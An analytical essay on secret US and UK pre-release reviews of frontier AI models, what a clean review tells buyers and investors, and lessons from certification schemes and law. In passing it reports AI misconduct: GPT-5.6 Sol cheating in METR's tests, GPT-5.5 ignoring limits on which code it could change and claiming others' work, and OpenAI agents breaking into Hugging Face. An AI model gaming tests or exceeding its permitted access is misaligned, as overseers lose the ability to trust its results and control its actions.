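For GPT-5.6, the review worked as a permission, although the United States has no licensing law for AI models and the White House does not call it that. Nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead with its open launch on 26 June. But OpenAI would have had to consider that it might lose its best product the same day, as Anthropic had.

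There is less evidence about later models. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back their newest models, which suggests that the practice continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. It is not publicly known whether any developer has since refused such a request or, if one did, what happened.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI cooperated but argued that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". It complained that the process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems.

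The point about defenders is the strongest. A model that can find security flaws is useful to attackers and to defenders trying to repair them first. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If so, thousands of hospitals, banks and software projects went without a useful tool during every week of restricted access, while about 20 companies already had it.

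OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a fast launch, and its claim about Sol came from its own assessment. The restriction looks more reasonable if the first partners run systems that many others depend on, because they can repair those systems before attackers get the model. Outsiders cannot judge how well this worked, since the government has not explained how it vetted the partners.

OpenAI took part in the government tests and wanted a repeatable process for future releases. It objected only to making the approval of individual customers a routine condition of launching a model.

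### What a green light tells an outsider

The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the Commerce Department had "signed off" on the model. Officials might have dropped their objections for any of several reasons, and the public result would have been the same. The sign-off therefore doesn't show that the model passed a test, though a buyer could easily read it that way.

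| Possible reason | What it would mean for a buyer |
|---|---|
| The tests found less hacking ability than officials had feared | The model is less useful to attackers than officials had thought |
| OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | The public version is harder to misuse, as long as the safeguards hold |
| The first partners had had time to repair their own systems | The model is as dangerous as before, and a buyer outside that group is no better protected |
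| Officials decided that more delay would hurt American companies | The buyer learns nothing new about the model |

The government has not published CAISI's results or its own reasons, so an outsider can't tell which row applies. Several may apply at once.

The launch is some evidence that the tests had not found an extreme and obvious danger of cyber attacks that officials thought they could prevent by waiting longer. By 7 July, officials who knew more about GPT-5.6 than the public did were no longer asking OpenAI to hold it back on national security grounds, even though their administration had just shown it was willing to pull a model from the market.

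That conclusion applies only to July, because the government can change its mind about a model that is already public, as it did with Fable. A new attack method or better software around the model could also make an earlier judgement obsolete.

Permission to release GPT-5.6 Sol is not evidence that the model is reliable, because officials deciding whether it would help foreign hackers could reasonably have treated its cheating in METR's tests as secondary. A software company that wants to use Sol for unsupervised coding should care a great deal about how often it cheated.

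The green light also does not show that a model is safe for a given use. The framework concerns models with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A school buying a tutoring system has other worries, such as harmful advice to a distressed child. Judging by what has leaked, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. Protect Democracy complains that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, independent evaluators could not find out whether the government's review would test for that kind of behaviour.

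### Which secrets matter

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its cyber benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use and for what. These risks justify withholding the benchmark, the threshold and parts of the test results.

The reasons for keeping the tests secret do not obviously apply to the review procedure. Outsiders could learn how long a review lasts, who takes part, whether officials may ask for a delay and how a company can contest such a request, without seeing any test questions. Protect Democracy is asking for this kind of information and has expressly excluded the classified benchmark from its requests.

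If the non-profit wins, the public will be better able to judge whether the government treats companies fairly, which would help competitors and Congress. It would help the buyer of a particular model less, because the buyer would know what steps the review involved but not what the testers found. To learn about the model, the buyer needs at least a summary of the findings. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the country should not accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions in place of verifiable evidence.

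### How pressure and secrecy change the evidence

Pressure makes participation less informative about the developer. Suppose 50 of 100 developers are careful and 50 are careless. If they can refuse without consequence, 40 of the careful ones and 15 of the careless ones submit their models for review. An outsider who knows only that a developer submitted its model can then put the chance that the developer is careful at 40 out of 55, or about 73%. If pressure makes all 100 submit, the chance falls to 50%, which is what the outsider would have guessed without hearing about the review.

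The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. A developer deserves credit for volunteering only to the extent that a less careful one would have declined. After June 2026, a careless American developer with a powerful model had almost as much reason to cooperate as a careful one.

Pressure can still improve safety. In the example, the testers now see 35 models from careless developers that they would otherwise have missed. A developer under pressure may also give the testers more help, as OpenAI did when it kept its experts in Washington. Compulsion therefore doesn't necessarily make the tests worse, and outsiders could learn more about a model from a compulsory review with published findings than from a voluntary one with secret findings.

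But when the details of a review are secret, outsiders cannot learn anything about the model from the outcome, no matter how good the tests are. CAISI may have tested GPT-5.6 thoroughly, and OpenAI may have fixed serious weaknesses that CAISI found. A buyer who knows only that the launch went ahead cannot tell whether that happened or whether a hurried check missed those weaknesses.

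## How buyers, investors, the press and the public read a review

Outsiders often hear about a review from a launch post, a news story or a supplier's sales document rather than from the reviewer. Each writer who passes on the account shortens it, and the qualifications are usually the easiest part to cut.

### From system card to buyer's file

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users on 23 April 2026. It described its safety work in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and in a launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, discussed the testing at a press briefing that Quartz (2026) covered. Help Net Security then mentioned the safeguards in a headline, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). The last row of the table is an invented example of what a buyer might record.

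| Stage | Words | What a reader of these words alone does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| System card | "strongest set of safeguards to date" | Whether they are strong enough for this model |
| Launch post | "worked with internal and external redteamers" | Who the outsiders were and what they found |
| Press briefing | "extensive third-party safeguard testing" | How long the testing lasted and how often attacks succeeded |
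| Headline | "expanded cybersecurity safeguards" | Whether anyone outside OpenAI tested them |
| Buyer's file (invented) | "Independently tested before release" | That the outside testing concerned cyber and biological misuse |

Even if every line is true, a buyer can learn almost nothing from the last one. Glaese did tell reporters that the third-party testing was "for cyber and bio". Without those words, the buyer could easily assume the testers had also checked whether the model gives accurate answers.

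"Strongest to date" compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones, not with what the model needs. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, which means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model's hacking skills grow faster than its safeguards, the strongest safeguards so far can still leave more risk than before. The claim also seems to depend on the software around the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 itself avoided forbidden content on difficult test prompts about as well as GPT-5.4. But The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had added stricter cyber classifiers, which it warned some users might find annoying.

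The card also contains unfavourable results. OpenAI took coding sessions from its own staff, had GPT-5.5 redo the final step of each, and judged the new model slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in several categories. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was low severity, and OpenAI cautioned that the test was a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it. Even so, a software firm choosing a coding assistant would probably learn more from these results than from anything about outside testers. OpenAI's sentence on testing in the launch post lists the kinds of checks but not their results.

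Small changes of wording can also mislead. In the card, OpenAI wrote that nearly 200 early-access partners had given feedback "on real use cases". The Next Web mentioned feedback from nearly 200 trusted partners directly after the red-teaming, but omitted the phrase about use cases. A hurried reader could conclude that nearly 200 organisations had checked the model's safety.

A buyer who saved the card on launch day would also have missed the information OpenAI added on 24 April about safeguards for the API, through which many businesses build on a model.

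The system card itself can omit information from a review. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did not include the comparison with earlier OpenAI models that AISI later published on its own site.

The press passed on some of the warnings about GPT-5.5. Quartz explained what the "High" rating meant, and The Next Web called OpenAI's tone notably more cautious than at previous launches. Readers who finished the articles would have learned that the model was more dangerous as well as better protected.

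### Announcing a review before it has a result

Developers and governments sometimes publicise a review while it is still going on. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it limited the first release to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement showed that Google was willing to have the model tested, but not what the testers would find.

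That report, from the news agency AFP, described the American process as one for "vetting" powerful models before release. The word suggests that a model can fail, but under Executive Order 14409 the developer decides whether to release it. Still, the headline was about safety concerns and restricted access, so few readers would have concluded that Argon was harmless.

British ministers have an interest in presenting AISI's work as protection. When Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, he said the aims were to identify risks early, "to test robust safeguards, to help keep people safe", as The Indian Express reports. He called the safeguards robust while AISI was still testing them. Argon was the only model he named, so a buyer could not use his announcement to check a supplier's claim about another model.

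### Advice to buyers

The business publication Raconteur tells British buyers not to defer to AISI, because AISI doesn't assess how a model will affect a particular organisation or industry and gives no guidance on deploying one safely. Raconteur advises buyers to run their own checks before purchase, treat the model like other security-critical software, and monitor it afterwards, since its performance can drift.

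This is good advice, but the same article overstates AISI's role. It claims that AISI can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp and may filter the truly bad models out of procurement. AISI offers no such stamp and can't keep a model off the market. A busy purchasing manager could make the same mistake, since it appears even in an article that warns buyers against relying on AISI.

A separate Raconteur article cites AISI's tests of 22 anonymised models. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts. Every model proved vulnerable, so a supplier who says only that AISI examined its model has not distinguished it from models that AISI broke into. The article concludes from these results that firms in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare can no longer leave security to trusted vendors.

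American commentators expect the federal review to matter in procurement. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Lisa Falzone, president of Athena Security, says a supplier's participation could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, adds that voluntary schemes often turn into market expectations, especially for suppliers to government and critical infrastructure. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet agrees that participation can become an unofficial requirement but cautions against treating any government review as a guarantee of safety.

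All three made their predictions in June 2026, before the framework existed, and their companies work in AI, security or compliance. Their comments are useful as informed guesses about the market but do not show what buyers have done since.

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick make a similar prediction in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026). They warn that voluntary terms tend to end up in procurement standards, sector guidance on cybersecurity, and contracts, and they advise companies that sell to the government or to regulated industries to watch for this.

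Suppose a large bank adds the question "Did a government body review the model before release?" to its supplier questionnaire. A developer would answer yes whether the reviewers found nothing or found a serious flaw. A small developer might have to answer no because its model was too weak to interest the government, so the bank would be favouring suppliers with more powerful models. Horwitz also expects large developers to cope with the review more easily, so the question could favour them for reasons unrelated to safety.

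An insurer pricing cover for a hospital's use of a model has to estimate how often that use will lead to a claim. A test of the model's hacking skills can't provide that estimate, although a known weakness in the safeguards might justify a higher premium or an exclusion.

### Investors

Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard warning that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has approved the shares or checked the prospectus for accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. This explicitly warns investors not to mistake a government filing for government approval. OpenAI's sentence about outside testers in the GPT-5.5 launch post gave buyers no comparable warning.

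Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that new models could develop so fast that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". If that happens, Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

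These warnings are about Anthropic's testing in general, but they apply even more to an outside reviewer, who usually has less time and access. A developer has good reason to be candid with investors, who may sue if it hides a risk, whereas it writes a launch post to attract customers. Someone deciding whether to buy a model could therefore learn a lot from what its developer tells investors.

Investors may not give such warnings much weight, though. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. Close readers disagreed about what this filing conveyed. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing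 the danger down. He also read the filing as maintaining Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. For an investor who plans to hold the shares for years, a lasting commitment to admit outside evaluators is probably worth more than one clean result on a model that Anthropic will soon replace.

An investor may also care about reviews for reasons that have little to do with safety. In June the export controls took two of Anthropic's products off the market. A developer on good terms with government testers could seem less likely to lose products this way, and so look like a better investment, even if the testers have found problems in its models.

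### Experiments on labels and disclaimers

Research on labels offers some evidence of how people respond to assurances about AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels that marked an AI system as audited and trustworthy significantly increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect held for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses and was stronger for high-stakes ones. In the interviews, labels eased concerns about privacy and data protection more than concerns about the system's performance.

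Unlike the labels in that study, the phrase "tested by AISI before release" does not state a favourable conclusion. The finding applies to reviews only if readers infer one from such phrases, which the study did not test. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not companies spending money. The stronger effect at high stakes is still a reason for care, because misplaced trust does the most damage there.

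Adding a sentence that says the review is not an endorsement may not stop readers from treating it as one. American makers of dietary supplements have had to include a similar disclaimer since the 1990s. If they claim that a product supports some function of the body, they must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) concluded that these disclaimers do not reliably communicate what they are intended to.

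A bank's procurement team has more time and help than someone choosing vitamins in a shop, so the same disclaimer might work better on the bank. But the supplement disclaimer only has to convey that the agency did not evaluate the claim. A disclaimer about an AI review is harder to fit into one sentence, because readers need to understand that a respected body did examine the model, but only for certain dangers and without deciding whether it was safe. They may remember the body's name rather than those limits.

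### The audit expectation gap

Accountants have long worried about a similar misunderstanding, which they call the audit expectation gap. It is the difference between what auditors do and what users of accounts think auditors do or should do. For example, some users expect an auditor to catch every fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

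Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) measured the gap in New Zealand by surveying auditors and people outside the profession. It attributed 50% of the gap to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require, 34% to unreasonable expectations, and 16% to auditors' failure to do what the standards did require.

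There is no reason to expect the same percentages for AI reviews, but the division is useful. Expecting three days of testing to prove that a model will never cause harm is unreasonable. Readers can reasonably want the reviewer to test the version that the developer releases, though no binding standard requires this. A reviewer who miscounts successful attacks has done the job badly. Clearer wording can correct only the first of these problems. If unreasonable expectations make up only a minority of the gap in AI, as Porter found for auditing, better disclaimers will leave most of the gap open, and reviewers and developers will have to change the reviews themselves.

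The comparison with accounting is more relevant to corporate buyers than the supplement research is, because the users of accounts include bankers and investors. Many users misunderstood auditors' work even though auditors had detailed standards and a familiar form of report. AI reviewers have no common standards or standard report, so the misunderstanding could well be greater.

### Whether buyers and the public are misled

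A sceptic could reply that professional buyers know better than to treat a review as evidence that a model is safe. Hayes and colleagues don't suggest doing so in their advice to companies about the executive order. They advise companies to avoid promises that depend on having a new model on its first day, to seek early access, to make it easy to switch models, and to check their contracts. These lawyers see the review mainly as a possible source of delay, and point out that it could make a security fix planned for the next model arrive a month late. TechTarget likewise tells technology managers that the main issue is how the review affects release schedules and product availability.

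Expert readers can be even more dismissive. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi went through the GPT-5.5 card, called the tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect new dangerous capabilities or alignment problems. He still thought the model was far enough from being dangerous, partly because of how other people were reacting to it. Readers who judge a model by one another's reactions could all be wrong together, but he was at least not relying on the fact that someone had tested it.

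This is decent evidence that careful readers discount reviews, but it comes from advisers and commentators, and few companies have a specialist who reads system cards. Raconteur says buyers may at first have seen AISI as reassurance, and its warning would be pointless if no one were tempted to see it that way. TechTarget suggests that many businesses might accept a short delay in return for stronger security and reliability, but the order's review concerns cyber capabilities, so it gives buyers no reason to expect a more reliable model.

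A purchasing manager who doubts that the federal review proves much may still prefer a reviewed model, because the choice will be easier to defend if something goes wrong. Colleagues who see only the completed form may then take the ticked box for the review as a finding about safety. To measure the effect, researchers could give procurement staff supplier files that differ only in whether they mention government testing, and compare their choices and risk estimates.

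The public may hardly notice a review. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has little reason to look for a system card, and the survey by Scharowski and colleagues can't tell us whether people would notice a label on their own, because its participants were shown one. Some of the news that reaches the public is unsettling, such as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People who never hear of a review can't be falsely reassured by it, but they may assume that somebody must have checked a product that millions use.

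Public inattention to reviews still matters to companies that buy AI models, because their employees are also members of the public. In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that people who use its Claude models on their own become advocates at work and "seed adoption" that spreads to teams and then to whole organisations, The New Republic reports. Employees may therefore have been using a model for months before their procurement team reads its system card.

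## How far a clean review should change a belief

A review is clean if, as far as outsiders can tell, it ended with no serious finding unresolved. A buyer who learns that a model had a clean review should worry somewhat less about the model. How much less depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of serious flaws that the review would find. The example below uses invented numbers.

### A worked example

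Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for review, and 100 of them have one serious flaw each. Half of these flaws lie within the review's scope, and the reviewers find 80% of those, so they find 40 of the 100 flaws. They also wrongly flag 5% of the 900 sound models, which makes 45 false alarms.

The other 915 models get a clean result, and 60 of them have a flaw. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 6.6% (60 of 915), which leaves about two thirds of the original risk.

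An outsider who assumes that the reviewers find 95% of flaws would expect 5 flawed models among 860 models with clean reviews, or about 0.6%. The true risk is 6.6%, eleven times as high. An outsider can be falsely reassured in this way even if the reviewers did their work well and described it accurately.

| Detection rate | Flawed models with a clean result | All models with a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
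|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 40% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |

In the first row, the reviewers flag sound and flawed models equally often, so a clean result carries no information at all.

The same calculation works for any starting belief. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a flaw after a clean result are the earlier odds multiplied by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate). Here that factor is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who first put the chance of a flaw at 30% should lower it to about 21%, and someone who started at 1% should lower it to about 0.6%.

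The 6.6% figure combines two kinds of flaw that are not equally likely. Only 10 of the 60 remaining flaws are within the review's scope, so the chance of such a flaw drops from 5% to 1.1%. The other 50 are outside it, and the chance of one of those rises slightly, from 5% to 5.5%, because the flagged models have left the group. If the review covered cyber misuse, a buyer concerned about cyber misuse can worry much less, but an accountancy firm concerned about wrong figures in tax returns gets no reassurance.

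A bad result changes beliefs much more than a clean one. Of the 85 models the reviewers flag, 40 have a flaw, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47%.

Outsiders should not assume a detection rate near 95%. The doubts Barnett and Thiergart raised in 2024 about evaluations support a much lower rate, but they are no basis for choosing between 20% and 60%. Developers could help by planting known flaws in test copies of a model and counting how many the reviewers find. The resulting rate would probably be too high, since reviewers are likely to miss the flaws that nobody thinks to plant.

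### When buyers check less

A review can also change what buyers do. Suppose each buyer in the example runs its own check, which catches half of the flaws that reach it, independently of the review. The table shows how many of the 100 flawed models end up in use.

| | Buyers keep their check | Buyers drop their check |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 100 |
| Review, and developers fix every flaw it finds | 30 | 60 |
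| Review, and developers fix three quarters of those flaws | 35 | 70 |

Suppose 100 models are flawed, the review catches 40% of them, and buyers' own checks catch half of the flawed models they examine. Without the review, 50 flawed models get through. If buyers keep checking after the review, 30 get through. If they rely on the review instead, 60 get through, which is worse than having no review. Replacing a check with a review lets more flawed models through whenever the review has a lower detection rate than the check.

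When developers fix only some of the findings, the effective detection rate is the detection rate multiplied by the share they fix. If they fix three quarters of the findings, a 40% detection rate becomes an effective 30%. Even a 60% detection rate would become 45%, which would still make the review a poor substitute for the buyers' check.

The review can still do more good than harm if some buyers stop checking. If developers fix everything, it does net harm only when more than two thirds of buyers stop. If developers fix three quarters, that threshold falls to about 43%.

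False reassurance could lead a sensible buyer to cancel a worthwhile check. Suppose a flaw would cost the buyer $1 million, and a check that catches half of such flaws costs $10,000. After a clean review the true risk is 6.6%, so the check saves about $33,000 on average. A buyer who believes the risk is 0.6% would estimate the saving at about $3,000 and cancel the check.

In practice, a buyer's check is rarely independent of the review. If the buyer uses similar tests, all 40 flaws that the reviewers find might be among the 50 the buyer would catch anyway. Fifty flawed models then get through with or without the review, and the buyer has paid to repeat the reviewers' work. If the buyer's check instead catches 50 flaws outside the review's scope, only 10 get through. Buyers should therefore test whatever the reviewers left out.

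This arithmetic can't show how many buyers check less after hearing of a review. Large companies with security teams may well check as much as before. The danger is greater for a small firm whose only check was an informal trial by one employee, because such a trial is easy to skip.

### What silence about a review means

In the example, every model had the same 10% chance of a flaw before the review. In a voluntary system, developers decide whether to take part and what to publish, and an outsider may learn something from those decisions.

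Economists have argued that good firms will reveal their quality and that buyers should think badly of firms that don't. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Even a monopolist therefore does best to state the true number.

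The same reasoning applies to reviews. Suppose outside reviewers measure the share of attacks that five developers' safeguards block, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each developer blocks the average, 50%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 30% from the other three, so the developer with 50% publishes too, followed by the one with 30%. Buyers can then infer that the only developer that hasn't published has the worst result.

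*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. But this result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when something is missing. Grossman's result also requires that a third party can cheaply verify the seller's claims and that buyers know the seller knows the product's quality.

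Reviews of frontier models fail most of these conditions:

- Outsiders often don't know whether a result exists. A developer may say nothing because no review took place, because the reviewers haven't finished, because the government wants the findings kept secret, or because they were bad. If developers with good results must also stay silent, silence is no longer a bad sign.
- Many claims are hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. "Extensive third-party testing" is much closer to the doctor's claim.
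- The developer may not know the model's quality either, and it can't disclose a flaw that nobody has found.
- Some outsiders pay no attention. Suppose half of the buyers never notice a missing result and assume the average of 50%. If the two weakest developers stay silent, attentive buyers expect 20% from them, and the average expectation is 35%. The developer with 30% now does better by saying nothing.

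The significance of a missing review also depends on who decides whether to hold one. Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that a missing certificate is informative when the seller commissions certification, because it suggests that the seller wants to conceal low quality, but uninformative when the buyer commissions it. A developer that could easily have invited METR and chose not to therefore deserves some suspicion. But if AISI did not review Mythos 5.1 only because Anthropic gave no one outside the United States access, outsiders can infer nothing about the model from the missing review.

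### Why a certifier may reveal little

Even when a developer takes part, the reviewer may have reasons to tell the public very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier with no competitors that learns the quality of a seller's product and decides what to reveal. In a range of settings, the certifier earns the most by announcing only whether the product exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

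As a simplified example of why, suppose products are evenly spread in value from $0 to $100, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier passes every product and reveals nothing else, buyers will pay the average value, $50, for a certified product. Every seller would then pay a fee of almost $50 to avoid looking worthless. If the certifier revealed exact values instead, a seller with a $30 product would pay at most $30. A $50 fee would attract only the better half of sellers and bring in an average of $25 per seller in the market, about half what the certifier earns by revealing almost nothing.

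Certifiers often do this. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers, such as the American safety certifier Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. They also compare a voluntary American energy label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with a mandatory one that gives the product's actual energy use.

The theory fits AI reviewers imperfectly. The American and British government institutes don't maximise profits, and METR mainly needs access from developers rather than fees. But a reviewer that wants many developers to take part has a similar reason to disclose little, because a developer with a weak model will be more willing to submit it if outsiders learn only that a review took place.

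Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In AI, competition could instead reduce disclosure if developers chose the reviewers who published least. A certifier can still be useful without revealing everything. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that having a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products, although quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

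### The TRUSTe privacy seals

In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal to show visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose automated systems entered a different email address in each web form, counted the junk mail each address received, and scanned downloads for spyware.

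| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less on seeing the TRUSTe seal. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here the untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

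TRUSTe relied largely on the sites' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Its members did better than average, though with only three bad sites the advantage wasn't statistically significant. The closer checks were slow, and the programme issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the seal attracted worse sites than average. The reply is a fair defence of the programme's effect on its members, but it does not show whether a site with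 the seal was safer than one without, which is what visitors wanted to know.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some users are naive and others are slow to learn to ignore it. TRUSTe's early members were reputable, and in his data none were untrustworthy in 1998, but 3.4% of members were by January 2006. He assumed that sites that behaved badly later had always done so. Similarly, if a reviewer of AI models earns respect through thorough early work, people could keep trusting its reviews after they become hurried.

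### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and years of falling public trust. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, and reported on their own progress each year. The codes set no emissions target, and the association required no outside verification and had expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

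King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where a typical firm's yearly change varied by about 0.4. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up improvement.

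King and Lenox argue that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Without the programme, each firm responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every firm displays the same membership, a poor performer looks like a good one and has less reason to make an effort. They acknowledge that members may instead have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

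Later studies give a mixed picture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. They estimated the reduction at 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69%, with their main method and at 0.66 with another. A plant's neighbours could therefore take membership as a good sign about the risk of accidents but a bad sign about toxic emissions.

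In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a new security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), and from 2005 every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no discernible effect of this change on emissions at 821 plants (*Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Both studies could have missed small effects, but adding an outside examiner clearly did not transform the programme. King later took the view that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (summarised in Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril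 of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

Neither programme closely resembles a pre-release review, in which specialists attack the model, but both show why it matters who ends up in the reviewed group. AISI said in 2024 that it chose models partly by their estimated risk. Suppose that 20% of the models it picks have a serious flaw, compared with 10% of models in general. With the detection and false alarm rates from the first example, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 13.6% (120 of 880), which is still higher than the 10% for models in general.

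### If every large American developer takes part

Since the export controls of June 2026, every large American developer has had strong reasons to cooperate with the US centre. If they all take part, an outsider learns nothing about any one developer from its participation, and should start from the average risk for such models.

The reviews can still make the whole group safer. In the first example, if developers fix three quarters of the flaws the reviewers find, 70 of the 1,000 models keep a flaw instead of 100. A buyer who knows only that every model was reviewed can estimate a 7% chance of a flaw in each, but cannot choose between them. With published results, the buyer could separate the 915 models with a clean result from the 85 that the reviewers flagged. After the repairs, 6.6% of the clean group and about 12% of the flagged group would still have a flaw.

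Full participation would also bring the market closer to the one that Grossman and Milgrom describe. When buyers know that every large developer has a review result, a developer can no longer hide a bad one by letting them assume there was no review. Refusing to show the findings then becomes a bad sign, provided the developer is free to show them. If the government forbids disclosure, developers with good results have to refuse too.

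A small or foreign developer's absence from the American reviews would still be hard to interpret, because the centre may never have offered it a place.

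## What legal weight the advice carries

A pre-release review doesn't bind the developer, but it can still matter in court. A buyer who relied on the review and lost money may sue the reviewer. A regulator may object to how the developer advertised the review. A developer that is sued may offer the review as evidence that it took care. No court seems to have decided any of these questions for a frontier model, so the best guides are older cases about banks, auditors and product seals, along with a few new statutes.

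### Suing a reviewer over a careless statement

A buyer normally has no contract with the reviewer, so it would have to sue for negligent misstatement, which American lawyers call negligent misrepresentation. This is a claim for losses from relying on another person's careless statement.

English law recognised claims for negligent statements in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964). An advertising agency asked Heller, the bank of its client Easipower, whether Easipower could pay its bills. Heller replied favourably but "without responsibility". Easipower then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that people who take responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because Heller had disclaimed responsibility in its reply.

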